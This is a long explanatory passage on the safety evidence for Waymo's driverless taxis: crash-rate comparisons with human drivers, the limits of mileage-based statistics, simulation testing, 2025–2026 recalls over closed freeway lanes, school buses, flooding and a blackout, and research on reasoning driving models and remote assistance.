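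Researchers outside the company have reached the same general conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities. The smaller reduction doesn't contradict Waymo's, because the institute counted all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, which is a broader measure. But the institute took its mileage from Waymo's own reports. It says that other companies publish little or no mileage and that no national rule requires them to.

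*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of the crashes they do have. The results agree with the earlier Waymo studies, though comparing shares can't show whether the total number of crashes is high or low.

### What the record shows about deaths

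At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first crash, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo was stopped at a red light with another car behind it. Waymo said a human-driven SUV hit them at high speed, causing a six-car pile-up. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes the second, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. A motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle.

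At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Two deaths is fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. With so few deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the human rate to almost two and a half times it.

The comparison is also rough. It counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo's miles alone, while the national rate counts a death in a two-car crash against the miles of both vehicles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, and it has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

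Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Koopman writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company has enough. If these are the only two deaths, Waymo's cars would have to reach 578 million miles without a third death to pass the easiest of the RAND tests. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars covered about 51 million in the following three months. At that pace, they would reach 578 million in about a year and a half. Reaching 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years, or about nine if the mileage grew fivefold along with the planned fleet.

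Crashes that cause serious injuries give some indirect evidence about fatal ones. Waymo's cars had 3 serious-injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Luck can't explain that gap, since even a pessimistic estimate of Waymo's expected number is about nine. Fatal crashes have much in common with serious-injury crashes, so it would be surprising if Waymo's cars were more deadly than human drivers on the same streets. They still could be if they avoided most serious crashes but failed badly in a few of the worst.

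Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software into the simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people cause. But it isn't evidence about deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

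### Software, roads and a fair comparison

Koopman (2025), in a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the RAND paper dated and listed reasons to distrust any such calculation. One is that every software update could invalidate the experience gathered before it, and updates may come as often as weekly. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made a similar point to Sataua.

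Waymo replies that it drove most of its miles recently, so older software counts for less in the average, and that it evaluates each release before using it. It also points out that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Waymo is right that it drove most of its miles recently. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars drove more than a third of the 271 million miles in the next six months.

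How quickly Waymo would notice a bad update depends on the kind of harm it causes. The company's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. If an update made the whole fleet as dangerous as human drivers, the cars would have about 15 injury crashes a week instead of 3, and the company would notice almost at once. A rise in serious injuries would take a few weeks to notice. But at the human rate, a death would occur about once every five or six months, so a problem that affected only deaths could go unnoticed for years.

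New roads are a harder problem, because past miles may contain none of the relevant conditions. Feng Guo, a statistician quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), warns of selection bias, since companies choose safe places for their first deployments. Waymo's local benchmarks correct for part of this bias by comparing its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but they can't predict how the cars would do elsewhere. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo leaves out freeway miles because it has too few of them, so the record contains no evidence about the Interstates.

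The results from Atlanta, the newest city in the data, are encouraging, but the sample is too small to prove much about serious crashes. Injury crashes there were 87% below the benchmark. There were no serious injury crashes, but only about two were expected at the benchmark rate, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, and Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a stricter comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than only the newest human-driven cars, so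 newer equipment explains very little of the difference. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

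A more important limit for level 5 is that these cars could call for remote assistance and drove only within boundaries that Waymo chose, so the record doesn't show how safe they would be if they had to drive anywhere without human help. It is still strong evidence that a level 4 service can be much safer than human drivers on city streets.

### Why a good average can include a dangerous tail

An average crash rate weights each situation by how often it comes up, so a rare situation can be extremely dangerous without changing the rate much. For example, a hypothetical situation might come up once every 10 million miles and lead to an injury crash in 1 of every 1,000 encounters for human drivers, but 1 of every 2 for an automated car. The car would be 500 times as dangerous as a person in that situation, yet this would add only 0.05 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise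 from 0.67 to 0.72, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

Waymo argues that its crash rate would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people face. That is true of common challenges, such as another driver running a red light, but the invented example shows why the argument doesn't extend to rare ones. Results vary even among common types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark and made up almost half of all the cars' injury crashes. Other drivers may be to blame for many of these rear-end crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the company's more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by someone else.

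Koopman imagines a more extreme case, in which every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. But every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Average safety would be much better, but the public would still be right to object. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots". Human drivers have them too, most obviously drunk driving. But a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake in every car until someone fixes it.

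Crash statistics leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. A car may drive past a stopped school bus or block a fire engine without hurting anyone, and the roadworks incidents that led California to ban Waymo from freeways caused no collisions.

### Staging rare events in simulation

Developers can make rare events common in a simulator, then adjust the results to reflect how rarely those events happen in real traffic. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one real trip in a million, and the car under test crashes in half of those cases. These cut-ins then cause one crash per 2 million trips, so ordinary testing would need millions of trips to measure the crash rate.

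If the simulator stages the dangerous cut-in in one trip out of 100, then 10,000 simulated trips will include about 100 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The cut-in is 10,000 times as common in the simulator as in real traffic, so each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Fifty crashes with that weight add up to 0.005, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives one in 2 million, the correct rate. In general, the weight of a simulated trip is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator.

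Real traffic is harder to handle, because a dangerous moment can depend on what several vehicles do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues, the team that described the curse of rarity, trained a neural network to decide when to stage a dangerous event. The simulated vehicles drive normally, based on recordings of real traffic, until the network picks a moment and makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous. The team trained the network only on moments when something critical was happening, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

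On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested software crashed about once in 6 million ordinary trips of 400 metres. In the staged traffic, it crashed about once in 300 trips, and after weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Measuring the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 staged trips instead of 190 million ordinary ones, a speed-up of about 2,100 times.

Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks in Michigan and had it react to simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each with ordinary traffic. These speed-ups, of between a thousand and a hundred thousand times, would make even the RAND distances feasible to test.

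The mathematics guarantees a correct answer only if the simulator can produce every situation that could cause a crash in real traffic, because weighting cannot make up for situations that never occur in the simulator. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and write that an ideal test would also include the weather, road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks. They think the method could be extended to these with more data. But as with any staged test, someone must first think of each condition, and this method also requires an estimate of how often it occurs.

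The simulator's probabilities also have to be right. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, the estimated risk from them will be ten times too low. Chen and colleagues proposed their power law for this reason. They note that few traffic simulators produce realistic crash rates from driver models fitted to real data.

A simulator may also leave out part of the car. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, would crash about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The test gave Autoware's planning software the exact positions of everything around it, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by a camera or lidar missing something.

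Researchers can also draw test cases from real driving instead of inventing the dangers. Guo's team at Virginia Tech took about 300,000 short segments from a database of 33 million miles of human driving and reduced them to a small weighted set that represents both ordinary and dangerous moments. But at the rate human drivers have fatal crashes, there is only about a one in three chance that 33 million miles would include one, and any situation much rarer than a fatal crash would probably be missing.

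## What driverless taxis got wrong in 2025 and 2026

The mistakes that got Waymo into the most trouble with regulators in 2025 and 2026 caused almost no crashes. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from recall reports. American law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the description. Waymo owns all the cars and can usually carry out a recall without taking them to a garage, by updating their software or keeping them away from certain roads or weather. The reports are short and Waymo supplies the contents, but they explain what the cars did and why the company thinks they did it.

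### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo spent years driving on freeways before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, even though freeways look like the easy part of driving. Almost nobody crosses them on foot, all the traffic on a carriageway goes the same way, and there are no signals. A year later, Waymo had extended these trips to the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

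Waymo reported two groups of mistakes in 2026. The spring group comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn group comes from a second recall, described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
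| 19 April | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered freeway lanes closed off with cones |

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them, but the May entries still followed. Waymo's recall report says that the cars were wrongly prioritising avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" not recognising the work zone. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, either fault or both may have sent the cars between the cones, and the report's wording does not make clear how often each was to blame.

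A car could recognise a work zone and still drive into it if its planner had the wrong priorities. Many planners add up penalties for each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total. In a simplified example, staying in the lane means passing uncomfortably close to a merging lorry, with a penalty of 8, while driving through a gap in the cones has a penalty of 5, so the car takes the gap. If the penalty for entering a closed lane were 50, the car would stay in its lane and brake. Waymo did not name the hazards its cars were avoiding, but a passenger's account is consistent with this explanation. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

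On 19 May, Waymo again restricted freeway driving, taking its taxis off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. This left passengers without a freeway route to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend (SFist, 2026). In June, it recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

The June software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. It finished updating the cars on 29 June. The recall report dates the return to freeways to 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it only on 29 July. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

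By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and three days later three more cars drove into lanes that a road crew had coned off.

The June fix had no obvious effect on the number of entries. Waymo reported 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because the fleet had grown and freeway service had reached Austin. People outside the company would need the freeway mileage for each period to check this.

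It is also possible that each fix corrected its intended fault and the cars then failed in another way. Missing a sign at a closed ramp and steering through a gap in a line of cones are different mistakes, though both put the car in a work zone. If so, the cars had to learn several kinds of lane closure separately. Waymo has attributed the autumn entries only to "unusual circumstances", so the public evidence can't settle this.

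#### The ban in California

Three of the autumn entries happened near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Sataua both give the regulator's account, in which all three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, though some press reports put the entries on separate occasions. All 13 spring entries fell on three days. The cars run the same software, so if one misreads a road layout, the next is likely to misread it too. The 24 entries therefore came from fewer than 24 distinct situations, but each situation can put several cars among road workers before anyone intervenes.

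The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came upon a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them to clear a stretch of road ahead. The Waymo tried to pass them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A video shows an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. An ordinary driver may see a traffic break only once every few years, but recognises at once that the police want everyone to stay behind them. A car that treats the patrol cars as slow traffic may try to overtake them. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a work zone, but a traffic break can happen anywhere.

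On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways. The order became public on the 17th. The DMV called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where they could encounter workers and equipment. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

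Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets, while continuing to test with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary one.

Waymo has called the events "largely isolated incidents" and reported no injuries or collisions in any of the autumn entries. Eleven entries without an injury are limited evidence of safety, because even if one entry in ten injured somebody, there would be a 31% chance of no injuries in eleven. The entries are few compared with the number of rides, but the DMV complained that they kept happening after Waymo said it had dealt with them, and the record supports that complaint.

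#### Why freeways turned out to be hard

Freeways have few kinds of road user, but their layout changes constantly. A crew may close two lanes at ten in the evening and reopen them before the morning traffic. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 90 metres during three seconds of uncertainty about the layout. On a city street it could usually stop and wait for help, but stopping in a fast freeway lane is dangerous, so the car has to choose a path despite the uncertainty.

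Work zones are also common on the road, and Waymo's cars must have passed a great many in years of freeway testing. If the cars were poorly prepared for closed lanes, either the software's training data had few examples of particular arrangements of signs, cones and merging traffic, or its priorities were wrong. Waymo described the Phoenix work zones as planned, so a data feed of closures might have kept the cars out, though it could not have included the traffic break.

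### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and holding out its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, because children may be about to cross the road. Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past these buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 instances in a letter that November.

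Waymo's cars sometimes failed to wait for school buses because two sensible rules conflicted (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). A car had to wait for a school bus, but it also had to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The rules had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new version, dated 20 August 2025 and widely installed by mid-September, sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus. The car then moved off to let the bus go while children were still getting on or off.

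In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus before its stop arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers noticed these events becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. The company installed a fix on its cars between 5 and 17 November, about eight weeks after the first case, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The district's figure of 19 may be higher because it includes incidents that led to no citation or had another cause.

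When Waymo installed new software that August, a situation that its cars had been handling became an edge case, although Austin's buses and streets had not changed. Koopman worries that an update can invalidate earlier experience. In this case, an update to prediction produced a new mistake in planning, which could not have been foreseen from the miles that the cars had driven with the older version.

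School buses with their stop arms out are common in cities but uncommon in a taxi's driving logs. They stop for about a minute at a time, mostly on residential streets before and after school, so a taxi that mostly drives between downtown and the airport may go weeks without encountering one.

In December 2025, the school district tried to make up for that by bringing buses to a car park so that Waymo could record their flashing lights and stop arms from various positions. But Waymo's cars passed more stopped buses in January 2026, in one case after a remote assistant had given the car a wrong answer. The recordings should have helped a car that had trouble recognising the lights or the arm, but they would have done much less for one that recognised the bus, stopped for it and then treated it as an obstacle. The car park also lacked the children, parents and impatient drivers that make the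 real scene difficult to judge.

The correction has not solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. The later violations may have had causes other than the one Waymo fixed, which would explain why the cars kept passing buses even if the correction worked as designed.

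Another Waymo stopped as directed by an officer at a junction, then moved off too early when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the instruction still applied, but a car needs software to store the instruction and determine how long it remains valid. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November 2026 and covered it in a second recall, filed on the same day as the recall for closed lanes. It is too early to know whether the correction will work.

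### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The company describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

Perception mostly worked here, since the car detected the water and classified it as a possible hazard. Judging the depth is harder. A camera or lidar can measure where the water's surface is, but muddy water hides the road underneath, which may be a few centimetres down or a metre. A person can estimate the depth from how much of a kerb or parked car is still showing, or remember that the road dips there.

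Slowing down was a compromise between driving through a puddle and stopping for a flood. It suits Koopman's damp road, but a car that drives slowly into deep water can still lose its grip on the road or float.

Waymo responded the same day by shrinking the cars' operational design domain. It changed their maps and added weather controls to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall, filed on 6 May, covered 3,791 cars and did not yet include a final remedy.

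Avoiding some roads during storms was not enough for long. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended its whole service in San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Atlanta because of extreme weather. SFist also linked the suspension to cars driving into flooded areas. Closing the service was safer for passengers, but the cars still could not deal with flooded roads.

Level 4 allows taxis to stay off the road in heavy storms, but a level 5 car could not stay parked through every one. It would have to tell a flooded road from the dozens of merely wet ones that people in Houston drive on the same afternoon.

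### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions or in the middle of streets and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign for every direction, and Waymo said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. This was a reasonable precaution when one signal failed at a time. During the blackout, the cars sent so many requests at once that the assistants fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

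A hypothetical example shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and request help at one in 20 of them. With no waiting, they would send 600 requests in the first hour. If the assistants can answer 200 an hour, a queue forms immediately. Waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but after an hour about 300 of the 1,000 cars would still be stopped at junctions. On an ordinary day, with perhaps a dozen failed signals in the whole city, the same assistants would have very little to do.

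Calculations about rare events usually treat them as independent, which would mean that a large fleet meets them at a fairly steady rate. Blackouts and storms violate that assumption because they affect many cars at once, as does a closure on a busy freeway, though on a smaller scale. An operator that plans its staff around the average number of requests from its cars will have far too few people on a day when every car sends the same request.

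Waymo's cars already handled most dark signals without help, so there was little to improve in that skill. The company's fix was to send the fleet information about power cuts, so that a car at a dark signal could take the district-wide outage into account and proceed with less hesitation. The company also said that it would revise the confirmation checks, which it had introduced when its fleet was smaller. If cars request confirmation less often, fewer should be stranded, but people will have fewer chances to catch a mistake at a junction where other drivers may not be taking turns. A test with a few cars and a few dark signals would not reproduce the queue of requests, so the fix will not be properly tested until another large blackout occurs with thousands of cars on the road.

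## How far the car can cope without help from the road

After each of these failures, Waymo changed its software, the way its remote assistants worked or the places where its cars could drive, while the roads stayed the same. Most developers also focus on improving the car and its support. They search recordings for rare scenes and simulate more of them, build models that can reason about what the cameras show, keep people on call, and restrict where and when the car drives. If this approach works well enough, nobody will need to put transmitters along the Interstates.

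### Finding rare scenes and making more of them

A fleet records far more driving than anyone can watch, so developers use software to find the useful parts. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a data set this way from the logs of Motional's cars. They cut the logs into 30-second clips and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model from Google, rate the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10 using footage from the front camera. Human experts checked every clip rated 5 or higher and confirmed that 82% of them were hard cases. The finished set has 20,000 clips from four American cities, each 20 seconds long.

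A clip qualified only if something unusual changed what the car did. A person in a costume on the pavement would not count unless the car braked or steered away. This rule keeps out curiosities, but it could miss scenes where the car should have reacted but didn't. The Waymos that passed the ramp closure signs in Phoenix might not have qualified, because they drove on as if the ramp were open.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, starts from the failures instead. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor, a tool that uses software to convert each video clip into a list of numbers. Clips that show similar things get similar lists, so Meteor can search millions of hours of video for scenes that match a written description.

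When Meteor finds a failure, it proposes a cause and looks for other scenes to test it. In the company's example, the driving system had missed several road hazards, and Meteor proposed that the system gave too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the surface. Meteor then searched for more scenes with such obstacles. If the system misses those too, the clips become training examples, and a second tool, Genario, generates artificial versions with other shapes, positions, lighting and weather.

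In World B's terms, this is an attempt to learn a family of situations from one encounter. It works only if the proposed cause of the failure is right. If the system missed an obstacle because of glare, training it on a thousand clips of other small obstacles will help very little.

Mobileye deliberately leaves out what it calls "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will probably never recur. Genario has the usual limit of simulators. It can put a lost exhaust pipe in fog but probably wouldn't generate a row of patrol cars holding back traffic. Mobileye gives no figures for how much either tool has reduced failures.

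Koopman thinks generated data will help with new combinations of familiar things, but he expects it won't be enough. He also suspects that when one large neural network does most of the driving, engineers may struggle to identify which new training examples would correct an unwanted behavior. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes and school buses after its updates is consistent with that, though it could have other causes.

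### Models that reason before they plan

A *vision-language model* takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Its developers train it on huge amounts of material from the internet, so it learns a good deal about dogs, leashes and crossing guards before they give it any driving data. If they add a part that produces a path for the car, it becomes a *vision-language-action model*. In the fullest version, the model first writes a few sentences, such as "A road worker is holding a loose stop sign. The car should wait." The planning part then uses both the images and the text to choose a path. Developers hope that such a car will cope with new situations as Olson's 16-year-old does.

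Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations help a car plan. They added three kinds of labels to their clips:

- *Spatial* labels describe where things are and how they are moving.
- *Decision* labels describe what the car did and why.
- *Counterfactual* labels describe what else it could have done, and rate each alternative as safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

Gemini models drafted the explanations and experts corrected them. Before correction, the experts agreed with 85% of the decision labels and 76% of the counterfactual ones. Gemini had access to the car's later path when it drafted the reasons for a decision, so some of the reasons may be hindsight.

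The team then trained several versions of a small model with about 2 billion parameters. All the versions learned from the same clips and differed only in which explanations came with them. In the test, each version had to plan the next five seconds of driving, and the team scored the path with this formula:

score = *C* × *R* × (0.3*P* + 0.2*S* + 0.5*H*)

*C* measures whether the path avoids collisions that would be the car's fault, and *R* whether it stays on the drivable part of the road. *P* is progress along the route, *S* is smoothness, and *H* is similarity to what the recorded car did. *C* and *R* multiply the other terms, so smoothness cannot offset a crash.

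The version trained without explanations scored 65.0 out of 100, and the version trained with all three kinds of explanation scored 73.1. The second version's paths were an average of 1.56 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 1.94 for the first. It also lost about a quarter fewer points for collisions and about half as many for leaving the drivable area.

None of these versions wrote any text while planning. The team also trained one that wrote out its reasoning and then used the text to plan. It scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 of a version trained on the same decision labels that planned without writing, and took more than eight times as long.

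So explanations helped during training, but writing them out while driving did not. This matters because the hope is that a car can handle rare situations by working out something new on the spot, as Koopman did with the dog on the invisible leash. The model that didn't write out explanations may only have learned better patterns. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the test clips came from the same cities and the same types of scene as the training clips, so a model could do well without being tested on anything really new.

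Another of the team's experiments is relevant to Waymo's trouble with closed lanes. When the team limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, the best model's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. Having fewer clips overall may explain part of the drop. If less variety explains the rest, a model has to learn many forms of work zone separately, even with explanations.

#### Reaction time and computing

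Written reasoning is slow because the model needs a separate pass through the network for each piece of text it produces. The table shows how far a car would travel at 65 miles per hour while four systems produced a plan. Alpamayo 1.5 is a 10-billion-parameter reasoning model from the chipmaker Nvidia, and *FlashDrive* (2026) is a method for speeding it up.

| System | Time per plan | Distance travelled |
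|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' model, writing out its reasoning | 1.71 s | 50 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.72 s | 21 m |
| Huang and colleagues' model, planning silently | 0.20 s | 6 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 0.15 s | 4 m |

FlashDrive saves time mainly by reusing its processing of earlier video frames. Successive frames overlap, so it doesn't have to process the whole scene again for every plan. It also uses less precise numbers in its arithmetic, and the planned paths are almost as accurate as before.

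Other recent designs generate less text. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaces sentences with two to six special symbols that stand for a reason and an action. In *AUGUstus* (2026), the model learns to produce the path before the explanation, so on the road it can stop after the path. *TacitVLA* (2026) lets the planner act without waiting for the current piece of reasoning, and it matches a version that waits, with up to 3.4 times lower delay. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tied each explanation to the things in the picture that should affect the decision. They labelled 416,119 frames from Waymo's collection of difficult scenes, and training on these frames gave better paths with shorter explanations.

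A plan takes 0.15 seconds, well under the time an alert person takes to react, so the delay looks solvable. It is less clear whether a car's computer could match that speed, because all four times in the table come from a powerful workstation graphics card, and a car's computer has to run within tight limits on power and heat. But engineers have been quickly reducing the computing required, and a car can also gain time by slowing down, at least on a city street.

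#### Is the reasoning good enough?

Optimists have a strong case. General-purpose AI models reason far better than they did two years ago, and driving models can benefit without carrying a huge model on board. Huang and colleagues used Gemini to draft explanations, then used those explanations to train a model small enough to run quickly. A better general model should write better explanations, from which the next small model should learn more. If this continues, the number of situations that need separate training could shrink faster than any highway agency can install roadside transmitters. A car with good judgement could also use it everywhere, including on back roads that will never have a transmitter.

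So far, though, general knowledge alone hasn't produced accurate driving. Without training on the new data set, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of the multiple-choice questions about driving decisions correctly and 38% of those about alternative actions. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 70% and 82% after training on the data. Even then, it never predicted a moving object's path over five seconds with an average error of one metre or less. Newer general models may do better, but these results suggest that predicting where a crossing guard will be in three seconds is largely a separate skill from knowing what a crossing guard is.

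Reliability is the larger obstacle. Huang and colleagues' best model scored 96 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. As a rough illustration, suppose this score means a crash in 4 of every 100 hard scenes, and that a car meets a hard scene once every 3,000 miles, about the rate Waymo's engineers found in their logs. The car would then crash once every 75,000 miles, while human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures.

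The comparison is harsh on a research model, because the other vehicles in the test replay their recorded movements and can't brake or swerve to avoid the model's car. A commercial car would also have further safety checks. But even a perfect score on the 1,000 clips that the team reserved for testing would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than about 1 in 330 hard scenes. At the same rate of one hard scene every 3,000 miles, the model could still fail once every million miles.

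Tests are harder when the model's own driving affects what happens next, because small errors can build up. *TacitVLA* scored 52.5% on the public part of one such challenge. A model's written explanation of its driving is also a weak safeguard if the path doesn't follow from it.

### People on call

When the software isn't good enough, a company can use a person's judgement instead. *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) describes a work zone where cones narrow two lanes to one, but some of the cones have been knocked over. The car can't tell which lane is closed, so it slows or stops and sends its camera and sensor data to a remote assistant, who replies that the right lane is closed. The car compares this with its own sensor data, then either follows the advice or stays where it is and sends another request.

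Waymo describes its system this way, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a similar one. Miller compares the assistants to air traffic controllers, who guide planes without flying them. According to Miller, some other companies, including Baidu and WeRide, have remote operators who can drive the car themselves.

Koopman agrees that remote assistance is necessary, and thinks robotaxis could not yet operate without it outside very restricted conditions. He says its safety depends on four things:

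1. *The car has to know when to ask.* An overconfident car may not. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, mentions two robotaxi companies whose cars drove into freshly poured concrete.
2. *The assistant has to understand the scene.* This may mean looking back at what happened before the request. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier, for example.
3. *The assistant needs enough time and control to fix the problem.* Ten seconds may be enough for a driver to take over on an empty highway, but Koopman thinks a complicated scene could take 45 seconds or a minute. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers more than a mile in a minute.
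4. *The system has to allow for the assistant's mistakes.* The car often has no way to correct them, so the company has to prevent most of them through training and monitoring.

Because of the third condition, remote assistance is mostly useful to a car that has already stopped or can stop safely. It usually comes too late to keep a fast-moving car out of trouble.

#### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

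The fourth condition failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

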